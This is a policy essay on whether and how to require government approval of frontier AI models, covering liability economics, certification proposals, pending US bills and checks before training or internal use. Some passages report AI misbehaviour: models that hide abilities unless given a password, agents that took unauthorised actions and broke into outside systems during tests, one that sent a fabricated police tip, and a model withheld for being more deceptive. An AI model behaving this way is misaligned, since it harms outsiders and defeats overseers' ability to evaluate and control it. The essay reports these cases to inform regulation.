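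Requiring permission first makes more sense when the developer could not pay for the harm or might never be sued, and catastrophic misuse of AI can meet both conditions. A rich developer could pay for a hospital's lost systems, but nobody could pay for a pandemic, and victims who cannot trace the model behind an attack have nobody to sue. One objection to requiring permission is that regulators apply a uniform standard to different cases. This objection is weaker for frontier models than for thousands of factories, because a regulator with a handful of developers can examine each model separately.

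The best argument for liability here is that a developer usually understands its own model better than any official does. But officials may know things that developers do not, such as which groups are trying to attack hospitals and what skills they lack. Shavell extends his economic model to cover a danger that only the regulator knows about, in which case regulation can correct firms that underestimate it.

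Governments can also combine regulation with liability. In Shavell's model, this is usually the best policy when the threat of a lawsuit is weak but still real. The best regulatory standard is then lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the riskiest firms will do more than it requires to avoid being sued. If the threat is too weak to have this effect, liability adds nothing. This suggests that lawsuits should stay available for moderate harms from a licensed model, but that preventing mass casualties must depend almost entirely on the licence.

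### What waiting is worth

The release rule assumes a choice between releasing now and never releasing. A government can also wait, which may be better if it will learn something in the meantime.

In the earlier case, *H* is 90 and untested release is worth 8.0. If a three-month wait would reduce the benefits from 10 to 9 but reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 0.98 × 9, or 8.82. Waiting is therefore better, even though the 2 per cent risk is well within the 10 per cent limit.

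Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after it has done only a tenth of its damage. Releasing at once is then worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 9, or 9.62, which is more than waiting is worth. Irreversible harm thus strengthens the case for waiting. But waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. If the harm is irreversible and nobody can discover the danger without releasing the model, the government faces the same risk three months later, and waiting is worth 7.02.

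Economists who study how fast to adopt AI disagree mainly about how people learn of its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* finds this reasoning sound for risks short of human extinction, but notes that it assumes harms can come to light without deployment. Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn about the harms by using AI, which favours adopting it faster. The published version, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), adds that the case for adopting faster is stronger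 if society can reverse the adoption.

Some harms are easier to test for before release than others. Testers can learn whether a model is able to attack a hospital's network by trying it on a replica, without giving anyone else access to the model. Laboratory tests cannot show how a chatbot will affect schoolchildren's learning over ten years. The argument for requiring approval first is therefore strongest for dangerous capabilities that testers can look for before release, and most licensing proposals concern these capabilities.

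Some deployments are also easier to reverse than others, depending partly on whether the developer has published the model for download. Even withdrawing a model quickly does not undo what users may already have done with it, such as designing a pathogen.

Withdrawing a model can also be possible but expensive, because customers have built their businesses on it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities like this, which are costly to undo and can be evaluated only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. For AI, such a promise would protect customers like the company that sued over Fable's suspension, but it would be reckless if a serious danger might still emerge.

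### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares the three tools in a single model. A product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. A firm pays for tests before launch, and everyone sees the results. After launch, evidence continues to arrive at no direct cost.

During testing, a planner who cared only about social welfare would abandon the product if the probability that it is good fell too low and launch it if that probability rose high enough. After the launch, the planner would withdraw the product if the probability fell back to an intermediate level. The firm in the model earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would skip the tests, launch at once and never withdraw the product.

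The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. A vaccine, for example, also protects people who never buy it. If the firm receives all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm of a bad product is enough without government approval. If other people receive some of the benefit, full liability discourages the firm too much, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. It would abandon some products that deserved more testing and withdraw others too early.

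Under an approval system, the government decides when a product may launch and when it must leave the market, but the firm decides how long to keep paying for tests. If the spillover is large, Henry and colleagues recommend dropping liability and making approval easier than the planner's standard, so that firms find the tests worth paying for. If the spillover is small, they recommend keeping approval at the planner's standard and adding liability, because firms would otherwise test poor products for too long in the hope of eventually getting approval.

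This affects whether a licence should shield its holder from lawsuits. In American law, the shield depends on the product. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval of a medical device blocked suits under state law, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that approval of a drug did not. Henry and colleagues would justify a shield only where the spillover is large.

Several of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI poorly. It places no limit on what a firm can pay, so it leaves out Shavell's main reason for regulation. In the main version, harm builds up while the product is on the market, which gives the government time to respond. Henry and colleagues also consider harm from a single accident. They note that liability would not then make the firm withdraw the product, because the damage is already done, so the government would have to force it to. The argument for lenient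 approval assumes that firms will abandon good products if testing costs too much. That reason for leniency does not apply if AI developers would finish their models and pay for the tests anyway.

They also find that lenient approval is common in practice, and cite American aircraft certification, where one manufacturer approved 90 per cent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. But the fact that regulators are often lenient is weak evidence that they should be. One of the examples cited is the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded after two crashes killed 346 people.

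### When the developer is too optimistic

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find a reason to require approval that would apply even if every developer could pay for the harm it did. In their model, a single developer can release an AI system over two periods, and the harm to other people rises in proportion to the number of users. A limited release in the first period ("beta testing") may reveal how serious that harm is, and the developer can then withdraw the system. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic the developer is.

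If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, charging the developer for whatever harm occurred would be enough. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it releases the system too widely. The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. To get each developer to release its system only as widely as it should, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

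A two-stage permit avoids the problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise, it limits the number of users for the first period, reviews the results, and then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. This reaches the best outcome in the model and still works if the developer cannot pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers are trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, which would make full payment less likely. If the developer cannot withdraw the system later, a trial period has no purpose, so the regulator permits or forbids release based on the expected harm, as in the release rule.

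The paper's strongest assumption is that the regulator's beliefs about the risk are correct. It measures welfare by those beliefs, so a permit based on them is almost guaranteed to come out best. If the developer's optimism is justified, the same permit would hold back useful systems.

The assumption that harm is proportional to the number of users also fits catastrophic misuse poorly, since one tester in a thousand could cause all of it. A developer can reduce that danger by choosing its testers. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as a real example of the testing they have in mind. But security firms that want to fix flaws may not try what a criminal would, so choosing testers carefully makes the trial both safer and less informative.

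In an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that neither approval nor liability was sufficient alone, and that when testing is cheap the best policy is to require beta testing and make developers liable for the harm. Both versions favour compulsory testing, but they differ on whether the regulator must also approve the release.

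### Which numbers the two sides dispute

Most arguments for and against requiring approval concern particular quantities in the release rule, so people who accept the rule can still reach opposite conclusions about approval.

#### The chance of danger

Guerreiro and colleagues note that even winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, disagree about the threat from AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about it, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. In the example with *H* at 990, lowering the share of dangerous models from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent raises the value of untested release from −10 to 8.0. Testing first then adds less than 0.6. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth of what regulators suppose can therefore reasonably reject a slow approval system without being indifferent to catastrophe.

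#### Lost benefits and delay

Critics think that *B* is large and that officials will take too long, and they usually cite the delays in approving some heart drugs. The two points matter more in combination. If *B* is 100 and *H* is 990, testing first still adds about 6 to the value of the release. But each month of delay now subtracts more than 7, so a review is worthwhile only if it takes less than a month.

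Some theory supports the expectation of delay. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose critics judge its decisions after seeing how they turned out. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approval even when it is not waiting for new information. A law could counter this with deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

The prospect of large, unpredictable damages in a lawsuit can deter innovation, as can a licensing requirement. In a separate paper on regulating innovation, Gans finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, but also cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

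#### Delayed defences

The release rule sets the value of withholding a model at zero. Critics object that this is too favourable to regulators, because a hospital without the model may suffer an attack that the model would have prevented. If withholding causes an expected loss *W*, release is better than refusal whenever *d* is below (*B* + *W*) / (*B* + *H*). With *B* at 10, *H* at 990 and *W* at 10, the limit doubles to 2 per cent, so releasing an untested model from the example and refusing it both have an expected value of −10.

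Even so, a quick test is far better than either. Releasing the models that pass and refusing those that fail is worth about 3.7, after subtracting the harm done by the refusals. The argument from defence is therefore a good reason to avoid long reviews and blanket bans, but a weak reason to skip checks altogether. A regulator can also reduce *W* by letting hospitals and software companies use the model during the review, much as the American executive order proposes for "trusted partners".

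#### Entrenched incumbents

A large company can pay for a long application more easily than a new company can. If approval keeps new companies out, prices will be higher in later years and some models will never be built. An estimate of *B* for a single release will miss these effects. Neither economic model helps much on this point, because each has only one firm. Henry and colleagues also assume that the regulator maximises social welfare, though they acknowledge that industry can easily capture specialised regulators. Guerreiro and colleagues list capture and high compliance costs among the risks of regulating AI.

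A common reply is to exempt small companies, or to apply the law only to models above a high level of capability. Exempting small companies conflicts with Shavell's analysis, because companies with few assets have the least to lose in court, so liability deters them least. A capability threshold avoids that problem by leaving small companies free to build ordinary products while still covering the few that could cause a catastrophe. However, a new company that wanted to compete at the frontier would still face the full cost of approval.

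#### Rivals abroad

Refusing a domestic model prevents less harm than *H* indicates if a less careful foreign developer will soon release an equally dangerous one. For example, if an attacker would use the foreign model instead nine times out of ten, the loss that refusal can prevent falls from 990 to 99, and testing first is worth only about 0.6 more than releasing the model untested.

But the foreign model may also replace nine-tenths of the benefit. In that case *B* falls from 10 to 1, the ratio of benefit to harm stays the same, and the highest acceptable risk is still 1 per cent. The argument therefore works only if the foreign model is a good substitute for attackers and a poor one for everyone else. That is plausible in some cases, since a criminal will download whatever works, while a hospital may be unwilling or legally unable to trust its network to a foreign system. It is less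 plausible for ordinary uses such as writing and translation.

A longer-term version of the argument is that delay at home lets less careful countries take the lead and set the terms for everyone. Whether this happens depends on the size of the lead and the length of the review. A country whose developers are a year ahead can spend a month on each review and stay ahead, but it could lose its lead if they are only a month ahead. Foreign rivals may also face delays, as Chinese developers do when they register a service. Guerreiro and colleagues leave competition between countries out of their model, and argue that governments need to cooperate when AI systems do harm across borders. If countries agreed to apply similar checks, none would fall behind by waiting for approval.

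## How would a mandatory approval system for frontier models work?

A developer would test its model against a list of requirements worked out with the regulator, then wait for a decision on who may use the model and how. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system in detail, drawing on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. The list of requirements is the hardest part to adapt, because aircraft requirements are based on decades of flights and accidents, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. The bills before Congress either leave the list to an agency or require less than full approval.

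### From application to monitoring

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador imagines a new regulator, the Federal AI Administration. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. No known model had exceeded that threshold when the paper was published. Developers would report their planned computing at the design stage, and the regulator could also cover a project slightly below the threshold if the design was unusual or the model was likely to have new abilities.

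A board of officials and outside machine-learning experts would oversee the project. The developer would need permission to train the model as well as to release it. Its application would describe the model, the training data, the schedule, the precautions during training and the security of the data centres. The developer would also predict what the model will be able to do at several points in training, and the board would set the precautions to match. A developer that overestimates the model's abilities would pay for precautions it doesn't need, while one that underestimates them may have to stop training while the board reconsiders.

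Training takes several months, and the regulator and the developer would use that time to agree on what the developer must show. The regulator would lead the writing of the "certification basis", a list of requirements that, if all met, should make the model ready for release. The developer would lead the writing of a plan that matches each requirement with tests.

*Certified Safe* quotes some of the FAA's requirements to show how specific they can be. A twin-engine aircraft, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For the coding model in the hospital example, a comparable requirement might be that it completes a break-in on the replica network in fewer than one run in a thousand, using the best attack software an outsider could get. If it emerged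 during training that the model could use the internet by itself, the regulator could add a requirement covering that ability.

After training, the developer runs the tests and submits the results as they arrive. Testers must try to bring out the model's worst behaviour, using the methods that its future users will have. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. Some requirements will be too abstract for any single test, so the developer must use several pieces of evidence to argue in writing that the model meets them.

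If the model does not meet a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask for a narrower release. Changing the model is expensive because the developer then has to repeat much of the testing. The developer of the hospital model would probably prefer to offer it only to verified security teams.

The approval lists the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. The conditions can include monitoring, procedures for shutting the model down, and security for the computers that run it. The approval need not expire, but the developer must report incidents and admit inspectors, and the regulator can fine the developer or revoke the approval. The developer and regulator must also retest the model with newer techniques, because it may become more dangerous without any change by the developer if someone writes better software for directing it.

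### Five ways it could fail

*Certified Safe* grades thirteen possible objections and identifies five problems that need much more work before the system could succeed.

One problem is that a developer could cheat by getting one model approved and releasing another, or by secretly using an unapproved model inside the company. Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability unless the user types a password, so a model could appear weaker to the regulator than it is. Salvador compares this with Volkswagen, which put software in 11 million cars that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. An AI regulator would need similar help, so Salvador wants legal protection for whistleblowers.

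Two more problems concern the evidence. First, regulators would write the list of requirements by thinking of ways a model could do harm, so the list would omit any harm that nobody had thought of. It could also miss failures that are tolerable separately but dangerous together. Second, even a complete list would be of little use without tests that reliably show whether a model meets it.

The computing threshold is also a problem because training is getting cheaper and more efficient. According to a projection Salvador cites, training a model with 10^26 operations cost over $150 million in 2024, but training an equally capable one would cost about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would want to raise the threshold to keep its caseload manageable, but also to lower it to keep covering dangerous models. Salvador suggests several thresholds, with lighter duties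 at the lower ones.

The last problem is delay, which could cause American companies to lose their lead over foreign rivals. Salvador hopes to limit delay by starting the paperwork before training and keeping the number of projects small. That would help, but the EPA's chemical reviews suggest that staffing matters at least as much. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, and *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 per cent of people with AI doctorates work in government.

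Salvador's main evidence that the FAA's process works is that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified, because they happened abroad. Salvador acknowledges that Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. The FAA's record is still very good, but its process depends on honest manufacturers even for machines that its engineers understand well.

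### Why drug approval is a poor template

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the more popular comparison, with medicines. Carpenter is a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA. He and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a veto based on the results, and they think each makes the other more effective. Companies test more carefully when a veto depends on it. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from their newest products, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. This incentive should carry over to AI, where a model is often out of date within a year.

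Other features of drug approval suit AI models poorly. A drug is a particular molecule, so the law can define exactly what the agency has approved, and data from thousands of patients all concern the same product. A model changes whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. A business customer may also make such changes without the expertise or access to test the result properly.

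AI's harms are also less predictable than a drug's. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have statistical methods for estimating its likelihood. For AI, experts can list some harms but can't give their odds, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of adopting the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

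AI risks may also spread from one person or system to others. Some biological medicines also carry a risk of infection, but specialists know many of the warning signs. Even an unreleased model can endanger the public because a thief can copy and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused.

Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The manufacturers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. A regulator that approved a model on condition that its developer keep testing it would need to set deadlines and penalise missed ones.

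Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres can probably detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. They expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to solve some of the problems. The reports that California and the European Union now require could provide some of that experience, if officials compare what developers predicted with what happened after release.

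### Rules that miss their target

A regulator could also do all this well and still prevent little harm. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues call this "regulatory mismatch" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their main example is a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them, and named DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. The exercise was widely reported and helped prompt proposals to license or ban such models. But Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. If a would-be attacker can get the information anyway, controls on laboratories and raw materials may prevent more harm than licensing chatbots.

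In 2010, scientists caused alarm by making a cell with a synthetic genome. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would build viruses at home, but the amateurs turned out to be mostly learning the basics.

The essay concerns the models of 2023 and says only that the added risk was unclear. The point about Wikipedia is much weaker for a model like Mythos, which can find new flaws in software instead of repeating published ones. But the essay's question is still worth asking about every item on a regulator's list. If attackers have a good substitute for the hospital model, for example, the government might do better to help hospitals fix their networks.

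Guha and colleagues also think it would be hard to write one licensing standard for a model that people use for many purposes, and they worry that licences would protect established companies from competition.

### Should the licence attach to a model, a use or a company?

A law has to identify who must apply before it can specify what they must show. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares three ways to identify applicants.

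A law can regulate particular uses, as the EU does for hiring and credit scoring. Developers can then build models freely, but many ordinary businesses have to do the paperwork, which may discourage them from using AI at all. This approach also does little about catastrophic misuse, since people planning an attack won't apply for a licence.

A law that regulates models puts the work on a few developers, but regulators need a way to tell which models are dangerous. Most proposals use the amount of computing in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this measure was already failing in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. The total is also hard to define, because a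 legislature would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing that produces artificial training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research. They estimate that only five to ten firms in the United States work at the frontier. Spending is easier to measure than danger, and a company stays covered when it changes its methods. The regulator can also examine issues that are not specific to one model, such as whether an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems.

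The proposal's main weakness is that a small company might find a cheap way to train a dangerous model, or modify one that somebody else has published. The proposal also specifies only whom the law covers. The law could require anything from light disclosure to strict approval, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say which they would choose. A legislature that wanted approval could identify companies by their spending and use a capability evaluation to decide which of their releases need it. It would still need a separate rule for small developers whose models cross the same danger threshold.

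### The bills before Congress

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All superintelligence, and advanced AI development | Powerful general-purpose models, under rules from the Commerce Department | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on large developers |
| Who decides | A new cabinet-level agency | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The developer, subject to outside audits |
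| Deadline for a decision | None in the sponsors' summary | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | None, since release needs no decision |
| If the authority is silent | Advanced development stays paused | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead |
| Status | Announced on 3 September 2026 | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and sent to two House committees | Introduced in the House, with a text dated 22 July 2026 |

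Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill is the strictest of the bills. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency had written clear rules and set up a process for reviewing models. If Congress passed the bill but failed to fund the agency, the pause would continue. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains is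 a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

The ban covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower bar than what most people mean by "superintelligence", which is something far beyond human ability. Read literally, the definition could cover many of the models that the new agency was supposed to review, leaving it with little to approve.

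#### The American AI Security Act

A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make the government's voluntary testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

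In the hospital example, the developer files its inconclusive results on 1 May. The NSA has until 31 May, or 30 June if it extends the review. If the NSA recommends limiting the model to verified security teams, the developer would generally have to comply. If the NSA has not finished by the end of June, the developer can release the model to everyone in July with the testers' disagreement still unresolved.

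The bill is therefore closer to the American chemicals law before 2016 than to the present one, because the old law let companies start production if EPA did not respond in time. If the NSA were as slow as EPA has been since 2016, most models would be released before their review was complete. But the deadline would protect developers from an indefinite wait, and could push the government to hire enough reviewers.

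#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on checking developers than on checking each model. Its main duties would apply to a developer that had taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model, but the developer would make that decision itself.

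Developers with over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. They would judge whether the developer controls catastrophic risk well enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh that risk. The bill also provides for emergency orders, which would give the government some power to act between audits.

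The bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it develops one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. Outsiders would then have no time to object beforehand.

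The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, which fits badly with what Salvador says about thresholds. Raising them would exempt developers of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But if dangerous abilities also get cheaper, the department would need a new law to cover the small companies that could then afford them.

#### Powers to intervene

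Two other proposals focus on stopping models that worry the government. A Senate draft would let officials block models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would provide for shutdowns after incidents. The power to block resembles the European Commission's emergency orders, since the developer may release a model unless officials act in time. A shutdown after an incident comes too late for the first victims, but it may prevent further attacks if the developer still controls the model.

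### When is an updated model a new model?

Companies often change their models after release. Requiring a full review of every change would prevent developers from fixing security flaws quickly, but requiring none would let a developer get a weak version approved and then make it stronger.

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights. Suppose the hospital model is approved in September, partly because it usually stalls halfway through a break-in. In October the developer adds a feature that lets the model keep notes and work on one task for several days. The model might now be able to finish the break-in. A law based only on the amount of computing used in training would not cover this change.

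The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers train the model further, and releasing the weights. The October feature would probably qualify. But the definition is somewhat circular, because a developer may have to assess a change to find out whether it calls for an assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria. Each company would then use its own published process to decide which changes count, much as New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring-software law applies to them.

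The American AI Security Act would require another NSA review after a substantial modification. A developer that made three such modifications in a year might face four reviews of the same model, including the first. This is manageable if each review takes a month, but not if the agency regularly needs two months.

*Certified Safe* has a lighter procedure for repairs. A developer that retrains an approved model to remove a security flaw would tell the regulator and usually keep the model in use while both of them repeat some of the tests. This is sensible because a long wait would leave customers with the flawed version. The tests are still necessary because training a model to refuse one kind of request can change how it responds to others. A workable law could let developers make repairs immediately on these terms but require a new review before they give a model new tools, more time to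 work or a wider group of users.

### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can obey a withdrawal order by switching the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once the company has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model this way, because anyone who has downloaded them can pass on copies, including to people in countries where the order has no legal force.

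The company also can't monitor how people use the model or make them install a fix. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which researchers did this easily. Salvador therefore wants the tests for a downloadable model to include such retraining. A regulator should assume that attackers will have the hospital model without its safeguards and will combine it with any better software that appears later.

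For these models, most of the monitoring stage loses its purpose. Retesting may show that a published model has become more dangerous, but revoking the approval would not remove it from anyone's computer. The regulator's last real chance to prevent misuse is before publication. It could reasonably approve a model as an online service but refuse to let the developer publish the weights, or make the developer wait until hospitals and software companies have had time to fix the flaws the model can find. Either choice would hinder researchers and small companies that want to study or adapt the model. The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision with the developer, but it treats publishing weights as a substantial modification, so a company that already sold access to a model would have to reassess it first.

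After a model is published, a government can still tell particular people not to use it. Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Agencies can obey such a rule, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital.

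## Should the check come before release, internal use or training?

A check at public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still training or testing it, as several models did in 2026. One remedy is to split the check in two. The developer's ability to contain a model can be checked before training starts, even though nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The model's abilities can then be judged from test results, before the company's own staff start using it.

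### The 2026 test incidents

The attacks on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and on three other organisations by Anthropic's models, which the companies disclosed in July 2026, all took place during tests. (An agent is a model that can act by itself through other software, for example by running programs.) TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, all disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October. About half reached outsiders, including Australia's Medicare portal and the US State Department. The executive thinks the true number of cases is probably over 80, but that figure is his own tally.

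Some of these incidents took months to come out. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a May incident involving its Gemini model. One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days. A lawsuit or withdrawal order is no use until someone has traced the harm to a model, and even the developers were slow to do that here.

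If someone had left the test machines in the hospital example connected to the internet, the model might have attacked a real hospital in April. Refusing the release on 1 June would not have undone the attack. An approval law could increase this danger by making developers run more tests of this kind.

Refusing a release also leaves the developer free to keep building on the model. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without asking permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train future models from the same base.

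### What each check can still prevent

Later checks have better evidence to go on, but fewer harms left to prevent.

| Check before | Evidence by then | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A large training run | The developer's plans, results from earlier models, the security of the computers | Escape during training or testing; theft of the new model |
| Internal deployment | Tests of the trained model, a record of its behaviour in training | Misuse by staff; harm by agents working inside the company; use of the model to build its successor |
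| Access for partners | Experience from staff use, tests of the safeguards | Misuse or leaks through partners |
| Public release | Partners' experience, outsiders' attempts to defeat the safeguards | Misuse by the public; publication of weights that nobody can recall |
| A major update | Incident reports, a record of ordinary use | Whatever danger the update adds |

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its agents, so a check before internal deployment could also have come too late. To prevent an incident like that, the check has to come before training or before each dangerous test. The American executive order puts its voluntary check even later, before partners get the model.

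The risk of theft or leaks is another reason to check early. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that once a dangerous model exists, someone can steal it or its developer can leak it by accident, even if nobody meant to deploy it. Removing its safeguards could then cost as little as $200, according to the article.

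But an early check cannot replace the later ones. CFG also describes dangerous abilities that appeared only after researchers gave a model extra software. The hospital model's October update could also bring out such abilities, and nobody could have tested for them before training.

### Internal use is a gap in the rules

A company may use its own model in ways that customers can't, such as giving it access to the company's code and having it help build the next model. The laws now in force cover this internal use poorly. California requires only summaries of its risks, China exempts services that the public cannot use, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is still in testing.

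OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the models that California and the EU regulate, applies its risk assessments to models deployed outside the company. It includes internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Those risks are different from theft of an internal model or misuse by an employee.

OpenAI's voluntary policy goes further. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. But a company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting this one.

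In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a procedure closer to what a law might require. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. As the model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product. It also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. A legislature could require the same review before internal deployment without adding much work, since a careful developer will already have run the tests.

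Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a stricter rule for one internal use in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. A company that trained two frontier models a year could not use its newest model for this work for 120 to 180 days of that year, though it could keep using older ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

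### Proposals to check training runs

*Certified Safe*, the plan modelled on aircraft certification, would make developers get permission to train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would phase in a similar requirement. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before a training run that used more than 10^26 operations. Later it would also submit a risk assessment covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its security against theft and its plans for testing. In time, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The regulator could also decide whether to allow the model's release. The government could deny advanced AI chips to companies that refused oversight.

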